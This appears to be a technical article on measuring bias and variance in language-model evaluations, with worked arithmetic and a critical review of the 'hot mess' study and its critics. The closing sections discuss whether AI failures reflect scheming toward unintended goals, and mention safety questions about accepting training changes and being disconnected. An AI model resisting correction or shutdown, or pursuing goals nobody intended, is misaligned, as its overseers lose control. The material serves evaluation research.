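The third split uses KL divergence. Suppose the possible answers are A and B, the right one is A, and a model gives A 90% in one run and 50% in another. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for A and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.894, gives a central prediction of 75% for A, whereas the ordinary mean is 70%. The bias is −log 0.75 = 0.288. The variance is −log 0.894 = 0.112, the negative logarithm of the total, and doesn't depend on the target. Allowing for rounding, they add up to 0.399, the average of the two runs' losses (0.105 and 0.693). The variance share is 28%, against 31% for the same two runs under the Brier score.

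Putting the model's output before the target in the divergence would make the centre the ordinary mean and change the split. *UMVUE-Type Estimators under Bregman Losses* (2026) derives both versions and notes that they are the same for squared error in one dimension. For multiple choice, the target has to come first because the reversed divergence is infinite whenever a model gives any probability to a wrong option.

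Even in the usual order, KL divergence is infinite if a model gives the right option zero probability. A model that only names an option gives the right one zero probability whenever it is wrong. Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale. This smoothing keeps the loss finite, but a wrong answer still gives a loss of about 27.6, the natural logarithm of 10¹².

### Thirty answers scored three ways

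Suppose a model answers a question 30 times, choosing between A, which is right, and B. In the first case it chooses A 18 times and B 12 times. In the second it chooses A 12 times and B 18 times.

| Right answers | Loss | Bias term | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | Zero-one | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 18 of 30 | Brier | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 18 of 30 | KL | 0.004 | 11.05 | 11.05 | about 1.00 |
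| 12 of 30 | Zero-one | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | none |
| 12 of 30 | Brier | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 12 of 30 | KL | 5.53 | 11.05 | 16.58 | 0.67 |

The answers are equally scattered in both cases, so each loss gives them the same variance. Only the bias and the total error change.

Under zero-one loss, the error in the second case can't be divided into meaningful shares for bias and variance, because a bias of 1 and a variance of 0.4 don't add up to an error of 0.6. Averaging the two cases doesn't help. It gives a bias of 0.5, a variance of 0.4 and an error of 0.5, because the variance raised the error in one case and lowered it by the same amount in the other.

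When there are two options and each run names an answer, the Brier share always equals the fraction of runs that are right, here 18/30 = 0.60 and 12/30 = 0.40. It therefore adds nothing to the accuracy on a single two-option question. It is more informative when there are more than two options. If the model chose the correct answer, A, 12 times and B and C 9 times each, its accuracy would still be 0.40, but the Brier share would rise to 0.55 because the mistakes would be split between two wrong answers.

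Under KL, each of the 12 wrong answers in the first case has an error of 27.6, so the average error is 11.05. We find the central prediction by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. The average is −11.05 for A and −16.58 for B, a gap of 5.53, so A gets about 250 times as much probability as B. The central prediction is therefore 99.6% A, even though the model chose A only 60% of the time. This is almost a majority vote, and since the majority is right, there is almost no bias.

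In the second case, the central prediction is 99.6% B, and the bias rises to 5.53. In general, when a clear majority of named answers is right, the KL share is close to 1. When the most common answer is clearly wrong, the share is roughly the fraction of runs that give a different answer divided by the fraction that are wrong, here 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. If the votes split 12, 9 and 9, A becomes the most common answer and the share rises to 0.99, although the model is right no more often than before. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, report cases where the KL measure "gives results opposite to standard intuition".

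The two KL shares also depend on the smoothing constant. Adding 0.01 instead of 10⁻¹² would change them from about 1.00 and 0.67 to 0.82 and 0.55, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which constant is right.

### When the model states probabilities

These difficulties are worst when a model names a single option, because smoothing then determines the penalty for every mistake. For their main results on frontier models, Hägele and colleagues instead asked models to estimate the probability that each option was correct. A single run can then capture uncertainty that would otherwise appear only as changes in the answer between runs.

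Suppose the model in the 30-answer example gives 80% probability to the option it would have named and 20% to the other. If it favours A, the right answer, in 18 runs, the variance share is 0.31 under the Brier score and 0.27 under KL divergence. If it favours A in 12 runs, the shares are 0.22 and 0.20. The two losses now give nearly the same variance share, and smoothing has no visible effect.

The shares are also much lower than before, because uncertainty that a model outputs in the same way every time counts as bias, even if it is reasonable given the information available to the model. High bias under this format therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is confident in a wrong answer.

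Stated probabilities don't remove the problem if some of them are 0% or 100%. Suppose 29 runs give the right option 90% and one run gives it 0%. With smoothing of 10⁻¹², that one run accounts for about 90% of the total KL error. Under the Brier score, it contributes 2 out of 2.58, or about 78%. That share is still large, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary smoothing constant.

### Choosing and reporting a loss

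The loss should reflect what makes one mistake worse than another, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results. For quantities, squared error suits cases where a miss of 5 matters equally whether the true value is 10 or 1,000, and the squared difference of logarithms suits cases where proportions matter. Absolute error measures performance better if a few extreme outputs shouldn't dominate, but it doesn't give the share of error due to variance.

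For multiple-choice questions, the Brier score is the safer default because it is always finite and needs no smoothing. When the model names a single answer instead of giving probabilities, the score is twice the error rate. KL divergence makes sense when the model states probabilities and confident mistakes should be penalised heavily, as when a forecaster calls something impossible and it then happens. Under both losses, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does best on average by reporting them. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) extends the split to all losses for which reporting the true probabilities is the unique best strategy. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) applies it to kernel scores, which can compare whole texts or images by their similarity.

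A report of a variance share should name the loss, the answer format and any smoothing constant. It should also give the bias, variance and error, because a share can rise when variance grows or when bias shrinks. For zero-one loss, the error rate, bias and variance are worth reporting, but a share is not. Recalculating the split under a second loss takes little work, since the saved outputs can be reused. Hägele and colleagues did this and found the same qualitative pattern under all three losses. If the model with the larger share differs between two losses, the report should state that the conclusion depends on the loss.

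Shares from different losses are not comparable, and comparing them can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model chose the right answer 12 times out of 30 and another chose it 18 times. The first model's share is 0.40 with the Brier score and 0.67 with KL divergence, while the second model's is 0.60 and about 1.00. The second model has the larger share with either loss. But if one team reports the first model's KL share (0.67) and another reports the second model's Brier share (0.60), the first model appears to have the larger share.

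## Estimating bias and variance from repeated runs

With a target and a loss, the measurer can run the model repeatedly and calculate bias and variance from the outputs. The formulas so far use the model's true average output. After 3 or 30 runs, the measurer has only an estimate of that average, and using the estimate makes bias look larger and variance look smaller than they are.

### The procedure

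For squared error and the Brier score, there are five steps:

1. Run the model n times on each question, without changing the task.
2. Turn each output into a number or a list of numbers, and average them to get the central prediction.
3. Find the squared distance from each output to the target. The average of these distances is the error on that question.
4. Find the squared distance from each output to the central prediction. The average of these distances is the variance.
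5. Subtract the variance from the error to get the squared bias.

KL divergence follows the same outline, with its own distance and central prediction. Hägele and colleagues used 30 runs per question on three kinds of task:

| Task | Runs per question | What changes between runs | What they compare with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge) | 10 sets of example questions × 3 samples | Examples in the prompt, random sampling | Probabilities for the options, or the option named |
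| Safety questions | 30 samples | Random sampling | The option chosen |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30 attempts | Random sampling | A list of unit-test results |

The MMLU sample was limited to 100 questions per subject, 5,700 in total, to save computing time. The safety questions come from the human-written part of a collection called Model-Written Evals. Some are about whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives, for example, and the target is the answer labelled as safe.

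The examples change only on GPQA and MMLU, so variances from different tasks aren't directly comparable. If a model had a higher variance on GPQA than on the safety questions, the changing examples might be part of the reason.

To get one figure for a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and the errors before dividing:

variance share = sum of variances over all questions / sum of errors over all questions

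Averaging the questions' individual shares could give a very different result from dividing the sums. Suppose a test has two questions. The model gets the first wrong once in 100 runs, so the Brier error is 0.02 and the variance is 0.0198, a share of 99%. It gives the same wrong answer to the second every time, so the error is 2 and the share is 0%. Dividing the summed variance by the summed error gives 0.0198/2.02, or about 1%, because almost all of the error comes from the second question. Averaging the two shares gives about 50%, which wrongly suggests that half the error is random.

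Adding before dividing also handles questions that the model always gets right. Their individual share would be 0/0, but they add nothing to either sum. But a few questions with large errors can dominate the result, so looking at the individual questions is useful too.

### Pass/fail tests

On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues compare a solution's unit-test results (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with a list of ones. They average the squared differences over the tests, so the error is the average fraction of tests failed.

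Suppose a task has two tests, and the model's solutions always pass the first test and pass the second test half the time. The mean output is (1, 0.5). The first test contributes no error. The second has an error of 0.5, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Averaging over the two tests gives an error of 0.25, a squared bias of 0.125 and a variance of 0.125, so variance accounts for 50% of the error.

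With a single test, the share tells us nothing new. If the pass rate is p, then

error = 1 − p

squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, as with two-option questions under the Brier score.

With several tests, the share also depends on how the failures are distributed. Let P be the average pass rate and S the variance of the pass rates across tests. The average variance is P(1 − P) − S, and dividing by the error, 1 − P, gives

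variance share = P − S/(1 − P)

If both tests in the example had a pass rate of 75%, S would be zero and the share would be 75%. With pass rates of 100% and 50%, the average is still 75%, but S is 0.0625 and the share drops to 50%. If the model always passed three of four tests and never passed the fourth, the share would be zero.

The same formula works for a set of questions that are each either right or wrong. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Results on individual questions were more consistent in the table set, but accuracy also varied more from one question to another. Since average accuracy was equal, more of the error on the table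 questions was bias.

A higher variance share can therefore result from a higher pass rate. If every test is equally hard and a model's pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, its variance share also rises from 60% to 90%, even though its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Anyone comparing two models on pass/fail tests should check their pass rates before interpreting a difference in variance share.

The number of tests also affects how much each coding task counts. If a solution always fails one test, the task adds 0.5 to the summed error when there are 2 tests, but only 0.01 when there are 100. SWE-bench's usual score treats both as failures, because a solution has to pass every test.

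### Correcting for a limited number of runs

Take the earlier model that answers 12 or 14 with equal probability when the target is 10. Its true squared bias is 9 and its true variance is 1. Suppose someone runs it only twice. There are four equally likely results:

| Two runs | Mean | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 12, 14 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
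| 14, 12 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Average | 13 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The average error is correct, but the squared bias is 0.5 too large and the variance is 0.5 too small. The variance is too small because we measure it from the mean of the same two runs, which is the point closest to them. The squared bias is too large because random variation in that mean adds to its average squared distance from the target.

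In general, the mean of n independent runs has a variance of its own, equal to the variance of one run divided by n. So on average

estimated squared bias = true squared bias + variance/n

estimated variance = true variance − variance/n

Kohavi and Wolpert also warned in 1996 that simple estimates based on how often a classifier gives each answer are biased, and showed how to correct them.

The effect can be large when runs are expensive. Consider a set of many two-option questions, on each of which a model has a 60% chance of naming the right answer. The true squared bias is 0.32 and the true variance is 0.48, so the share should be 0.60. The uncorrected estimates would average:

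| Independent runs per question | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

If one team ran this model 3 times per question and another ran it 30 times, they would report shares of about 0.40 and 0.58 for identical behaviour.

The correction for squared error is to divide the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance, then subtract the result from the error to get the squared bias. Yang and colleagues estimated both terms this way from pairs of networks. In the two-run example, the corrected variances are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average to the correct value, 1. If a published share comes from n independent runs per question and is uncorrected, multiplying it by n/(n − 1) has the same effect. When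 n is 3, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.60.

The corrected squared bias on a single question can be negative. If the target were 13 and the two runs gave 12 and 14, the mean squared error would be 1 and the corrected variance 2, leaving a squared bias of −1. Replacing negative values with zero would make the total squared bias too high, because they balance questions where the estimate happens to be too large.

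Hägele and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no unbiased estimators exist for their KL and Brier measures. For the Brier score, this is too pessimistic. It is a squared distance, so dividing by n − 1 gives unbiased estimates of the variance and squared bias when the runs are independent. (Their ratio can still be slightly off, but this matters little with many questions.)

The variance is harder to estimate for KL divergence. Yang and colleagues couldn't find an unbiased estimator, so they added runs until the estimated variance stopped changing. The jackknife, proposed by Maurice Quenouille in 1949 and described in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016), gives an approximate correction. The measurer recalculates the variance with each run left out in turn and averages the results. They then subtract this average from the full estimate, multiply the difference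 by n − 1, and add the result to the full estimate.

If two runs give 12 and 14, their variance is 1 when dividing by n, and leaving out either run gives 0. The jackknife multiplies this difference of 1 by n − 1, which is also 1 here, and adds the result back. This gives 2, the same as dividing by n − 1 in the first place. For KL divergence, the jackknife removes most of the error when there are enough runs, but it can be unreliable when each run outputs a single option and the vote is close, because leaving out one run may change the majority.

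### Runs that share a prompt

The correction assumes that the runs are independent, but in the GPQA and MMLU protocol the 30 runs come in groups of three that share the same example questions. If a set of examples pushes the model towards option B, it does so in all three runs.

The total variance has two components. The between-prompt variance, B, measures how much the model's average answer changes from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance, W, measures how much its answers change when the prompt stays the same. With 10 prompts and 3 samples of each, the mean of all 30 runs has a variance of B/10 + W/30. Taking more samples of each prompt reduces only the W term, so reducing the B term requires more prompts.

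If all of the variance is between prompts, the 30 runs are equivalent to 10 independent ones. In the example with a true share of 0.60, the uncorrected estimate would then be 0.54 instead of 0.58. If B and W are equal, the runs are equivalent to 15 independent ones. Dividing by 29 fully corrects the estimate only if the prompts make no difference.

To estimate the two components separately:

1. Calculate the variance of the runs within each prompt, dividing by the number of samples minus 1. The average over prompts is W.
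2. Calculate the mean output for each prompt, then the variance of these means, dividing by the number of prompts minus 1.
3. Subtract W divided by the number of samples per prompt. What remains is B. The subtraction is necessary because the prompt means would differ a little by chance even if the prompts had no effect.
4. Add B and W to get the total variance, and subtract the total from the error to get the squared bias.

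Suppose the target is 10, one prompt gives 11 and 13, and another gives 15 and 17. The variance within each prompt is W = 2. The prompt means are 12 and 16, and their variance is 8. Subtracting W/2 = 1 leaves B = 7, so the total variance is 2 + 7 = 9. The mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 25 + 49)/4 = 21, so the squared bias is 21 − 9 = 12 and the variance share is 9/21, or 43%.

Treating the four runs as independent would give a variance of 20/3, or about 6.7, and a share of 32%. With no correction, the share would be 24%. Two prompts are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to estimate B reliably. For lists of probabilities, the measurer can apply the same steps to each position and add up the results.

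How people use the model determines which components count as variance. If a company always uses the same prompt, only W does. The prompt's effect is the same every time, so it is part of the bias. For a chatbot whose users all phrase their requests differently, both components are variance.

### How to spend a limited number of runs

Hägele and colleagues tested whether 30 runs were enough by collecting 100 answers per question from OpenAI's o3-mini on GPQA and repeatedly drawing smaller samples from them. The averages over all questions stabilised at around 30 runs. They caution that results for individual questions may not stabilise by then, because more runs can turn up rare answers. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs.

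When estimating a figure for a whole test, it is usually better to run many questions a few times each than a few questions many times. For example, 3,000 runs could be split into 30 runs on each of 100 questions or 3 runs on each of 1,000. The second design gives poor estimates for individual questions, but these errors largely cancel over 1,000 questions if the measurer corrects for the small number of runs. Each question needs at least two runs.

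The same reasoning applies to prompts. Fifteen prompts with 2 samples each use as many samples as 10 prompts with 3, but give a better estimate of the variation between prompts and still let the measurer separate it from the variation between samples of the same prompt. Thirty prompts with one sample each would give 30 independent runs, but would not show how much of the variance came from the prompts.

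A pilot before the main experiment can show where the variation comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* suggests using at least 30 questions, 2 prompts and 3 repeats. These come to about 180 runs, which cost less than a dollar and are enough to identify the largest source of variation. A usable estimate of its size requires at least 3 prompts and 5 repeats. When the goal is only an average score, repeats may be a poor use of money. On MMLU, spending the budget first on more questions and then on more prompts halved the error in estimated accuracy compared with standard testing on a single prompt.

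### Putting an interval on the share

A variance share calculated from 200 questions would be different with another 200. The measurer can estimate how different by using the bootstrap, which means drawing 200 questions at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and calculating the share from the ones drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval for the share.

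Suppose there are only three questions, with variances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 and errors of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Variance's share of the total error is 0.5/2 = 25%. If a resample contains the first question twice and the second once, the share is 0.9/2 = 45%. If it contains the second twice and the third once, the share is 0.2/2.5 = 8%. Such a wide range suggests that three questions are too few for a precise estimate.

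When resampling questions, the measurer should keep all the runs on a question together and use each question's corrected variance and error in the sums. If several questions are closely related, such as coding tasks from the same project, it's better to resample whole projects. When comparing two models, the measurer should draw the same questions for both and calculate the difference in their shares in each resample, since some questions are hard for both models.

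This interval is for conclusions about a wider population of similar questions. If only the listed questions matter, the uncertainty comes from the runs, and the measurer should resample those within each question. But a resample of three runs usually contains duplicates, which reduces the estimated variance by another third on average, so the estimate needs a second correction.

If every question uses the same few prompts, resampling questions also misses the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it. In a political ideology rating task from *Hidden Measurement Error*, ordinary 95% intervals for the average score contained the true value only 49% of the time because they ignored variation from prompts and from the models doing the rating. A simple check for a variance share is to leave out each prompt in turn and see how much the result changes.

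### What to report

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the sampling settings and the scoring method. The company matters because two providers can run nominally the same model with different numerical precision or limits on text length. For a variance share, the report should also give the number of prompts and of runs per prompt, any correction for limited runs, and the method used to calculate the interval.

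The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text, can greatly change variance's share of the error. Suppose a model chooses between two options in a single step and gives the right one a 40% probability. If it samples from those probabilities, its squared bias is 0.72 and its variance is 0.48, so variance makes up 40% of the error. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the more likely option, which is wrong, so its squared bias is 2 and its variance is 0, even though its underlying uncertainty is the same. The experiment should therefore use the same temperature that people will use. Hägele and colleagues followed the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, including a temperature of 0.6.

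Reports also need to explain what happened to answers that the software couldn't read. Hägele and colleagues replaced these with equal probabilities for all the options. With four options, that gives a Brier score of 0.75, compared with 2 for naming a wrong option. Under KL divergence with their smoothing, the loss is about 1.4, compared with 27.6 for a wrong option. Relative to a wrong answer, an unreadable one is therefore penalised much more heavily under the Brier score than under KL. The team saw slight differences between their KL and Brier results for the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, which sometimes gave unreadable answers.

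If a model answers correctly in 90% of runs and produces something unreadable in the rest, replacing each unreadable answer with equal probabilities gives an error of 0.075, of which variance makes up 90%. Dropping the unreadable answers instead gives an error of zero. If every answer is unreadable, the replacement makes the model look perfectly consistent, with a squared bias of 0.75 and no variance, whatever it wrote. The treatment of unreadable answers had little effect on the results for the frontier models that Hägele and colleagues asked for probabilities. The rate of badly formatted answers was zero for o3-mini, at most 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 4, and between 0.9% and 1.8% for o4-mini.

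Runs that end early also need a scoring rule. In the coding experiment, the team limited each attempt to 250 messages and one hour. When an attempt hit either limit, they scored it as if the agent had left the code unchanged, so tests that passed at the start still counted as passes. If a model runs out of time on half of its attempts and solves the task on the others, the difference counts as variance. If it runs out of time on every attempt, all of its error is bias, and a longer time limit might remove it.

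## What repeated runs have shown about language models, and the dispute over it

Hägele and colleagues used repeated runs to study how variance's share of the error changes with longer reasoning and larger models. They did the work in summer 2025, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To compare sizes, they used models that anyone can download, mainly the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

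The team predicts that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. Critics accept some of the measurements but dispute the prediction.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions in each test by how much a model wrote on average, or for coding tasks by how many actions it took. They then divided the questions into equal groups and calculated variance's share of the error in each. On both GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, that share was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions, though the size of the rise varied. On the coding tasks, o3-mini started with the lowest share, but its share rose fastest.

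The safety questions are weaker evidence. The team's charts for the multiple-choice versions omit question sets without a noticeable trend, so they can't show how common the pattern is. In the most striking example, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every run between two answers to a question about being disconnected, but the team chose that example for its high variance.

Models were less accurate on the questions that made them reason longer. Lower accuracy tends to reduce the variance share, as the pass/fail formula showed, so it can't explain the rise. (The coding results for o3-mini are a partial exception, because it solved more tasks when it took more actions.) Hard questions might still differ from easy ones in other ways, so the team also split each question's runs at the median length and compared the two halves. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the variance share was much higher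 in the longer runs.

A post titled *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make a plausible case for more of the options than a short one can. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right in 60% of its runs, whether it reasons briefly or at length. After brief reasoning, all its mistakes are B, because B is the only wrong option that looks plausible. After long reasoning, its mistakes are split evenly among B, C and D. The variance share under the Brier score rises from 60% to 73%, with no change in accuracy.

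The critic accepts that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, but doubts that the experiment reveals anything about the models. Another of the team's results suggests that length itself isn't the cause. Users can set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons. On GPQA, raising the budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made errors inconsistent, a bigger budget should have raised the variance share. An unusually long run may instead be a sign that the model is struggling. That would be a reason to run the task again and compare the answers, but not to cut the budget.

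Another critic objects that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. An agent on a long task may lose track of an instruction given at the start, fail to look up available information, or have learned the wrong priorities. The critic proposes rerunning failed tasks with two changes. If repeating the instruction just before the decision fixes the failure, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If prompting the agent to gather more information fixes it, the agent hadn't looked. Failures that persist after both changes probably come from wrong priorities.

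The critic expects lost instructions to be the main cause and to become more common as runs get longer, but hasn't tested this. The variance share can't separate these causes, because losing the instruction produces bias if it happens in every run and a mixture of bias and variance if it happens in half of them.

*ARIA* (2026), a framework that uses AI to test car infotainment systems, gives a small example with a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran six test scenarios five times each. Scenarios that needed one to three steps ended the same way every time, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. Some runs hit a limit on steps or retries before reaching a verdict, but none reached conflicting verdicts. With so few scenarios this is only suggestive, but it shows that longer tasks can produce variance simply by giving a run more chances to break down.

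### Larger models

To study model size, Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made smaller errors in every group. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as models grew, so variance made up a smaller share of the error. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so variance's share stayed level or rose, although the team called this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in variance's share on the hardest questions.

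The team also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained small models, with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was quadratic, shaped like a bowl but with four dimensions instead of two. A hand-written program produced thousands of paths by repeatedly stepping a fixed distance downhill, and the models learned to predict its next step. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the team compared the final positions with the bottom of the bowl.

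Larger models finished closer to the minimum. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

Unlike in the other experiments, the variance here is how much the final positions varied between starting points. The models always chose the most probable next symbol, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. Suppose the bottom is at 0, and a model always stops at −1 when it starts on the left and at 1 when it starts on the right. Its mean position is 0, so it has no bias and all of its error is variance, even though it makes the same mistake every time it starts from the same side.

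In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues that the experiments don't justify the paper's conclusions about future AI. One objection is that the small models were biased because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming for somewhere else. Commenter David Johnston replied that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers. But he thinks the paper provides only "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI would be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

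RobertM's objection seems right for this experiment. Every path in the training data led towards the same point, so the models had little chance to learn a different aim. Training models on paths compatible with two different goals would better test whether they learn the right goal before or after the skill to reach it.

The paper also includes a survey of 15 people, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, first published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities between them, including AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

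The survey deserves little weight because it collected the opinions of 11 raters and measured no errors. One commenter on RobertM's post also points out that the definition of coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. A thermostat does well on that test because it is simple, while a person with many interests does badly even if they pursue each one competently.

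### How the measure affects the size results

RobertM also objects that the paper overemphasises cases where the share rose with size. For Gemma 3, the share fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM thinks the rises for Qwen3 are noise.

Hägele and colleagues do say in the paper's abstract that the effect depends on the experiment, and they now call the relationship "inconsistent" in their blog post. In reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that greater intelligence is robustly linked to less consistent errors in two of the three settings, the toy optimiser and the survey. But those two settings are the least informative about the language models people use, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees that the results for language models are mixed.

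Graham and colleagues went back to the team's raw data and found that better accuracy can raise the variance share on multiple-choice tests, as it does on pass/fail tests. When models name a single option, the variance share under KL divergence is roughly

variance share ≈ runs that differ from the model's most common answer / runs that are wrong

with both counts taken over the whole test. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the bottom of this fraction but not to the top. As models improve, they have fewer such questions, so the share can rise even if their answers are becoming more stable.

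Here is a made-up test of 10 questions with 10 runs each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it usually gets right | 5, with 3 wrong runs on each | 9, with 1 wrong run on each |
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 5 | 1 |
| Runs that differ from its most common answer | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong runs | 65 | 19 |
| Approximate variance share | 23% | 47% |

The larger model changes its answer less often than the smaller one, but its variance share is twice as high.

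Graham and colleagues found something similar in the real data. They calculated four other measures for the hardest fifth of MMLU:

- how widely the answers were distributed over the options (their entropy)
- how often two runs disagreed
- how often a run differed from the model's most common answer
- how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right

All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

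These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Larger models answered hard questions more consistently, but in some model families consistent mistakes fell even faster than inconsistent ones, so inconsistent mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The absolute measures, which improved with size, are the ones to use for estimating how often a model will behave unpredictably. The variance share is useful for deciding how to fix the remaining errors.

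The effect of accuracy matters less for the comparison of reasoning lengths, since longer reasoning didn't generally go with better accuracy.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging several answers can reduce inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, with a probability for each option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected for independent answers, averaging E of them cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged.

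In the earlier example, the squared bias was 0.32 and the variance was 0.48. Averaging 4 answers would cut the variance to 0.12 and the total error from 0.80 to 0.44. Averaging 32 would cut the variance to 0.015 and the total error to about 0.34, almost all of it from bias.

Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file or sending an email can't be undone and averaged with 31 alternatives. The team thinks other forms of error correction could have a similar effect. For example, an agent could compare several plans before acting on one.

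### The word "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called the share of error due to variance "incoherence", and this word caused much of the argument. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same output to every question counts as perfectly coherent because its output never varies.

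One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This author distinguished it from two other things that people might call coherence, which are making few errors and making related errors within a single run. Hägele and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the abstract on the conference's website still uses "incoherence". A later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

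The team also revised its blog post. According to the passages that RobertM quotes, the team originally claimed, under the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", that larger models don't reliably become less incoherent on hard problems. The heading now refers only to errors. The team replaced a point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with one about its method needing well-defined targets. But it still presents the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

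### Consistent errors in newer models

Several papers from 2026 have looked for consistent errors in newer models, although they don't calculate a variance share. The clearest case is *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which tested whether models that process images can follow a path through a picture and list eight colours in order. When two runs on the same picture both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model (46.5% for GPT-5.4). Random mistakes would rarely match because there are so many possible sequences. Much of this error must therefore be bias.

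*MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error with the second set after an error with the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not chance.

That conclusion is too strong, because a high ratio can also mean that some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on 90 yes-or-no questions and a 50% chance on 10 others, and every error is independent. After one error, the chance of a second error on the same question is about 43%, because the question is probably a hard one. After a correct answer, the chance of an error is less than 4%. The ratio is about 12, higher than Gemini's, although the model is guessing on the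 hard questions. Variance makes up 57% of its error under the Brier score.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) has a similar limitation. It gave models many versions of the same problems with different values filled in, and found that failures were concentrated on a few values. This shows that some inputs are much harder for a model than others, but finding out whether the errors are consistent would also require checking whether the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

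These tests cover different tasks from those of Hägele and colleagues, so they don't refute the finding about longer reasoning. But the repeated colour sequences show that newer models can still make many consistent errors, at least on some tasks.

### From errors to unintended goals

The hardest question is whether these results predict how an AI would behave if it had a goal that nobody intended. Most of the experiments measured mistakes in science, general knowledge and programming. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times has high bias, but the likely reason is a misconception. Consistent errors on these tests are therefore not evidence of a wrong goal, and inconsistent errors are only weak evidence against one.

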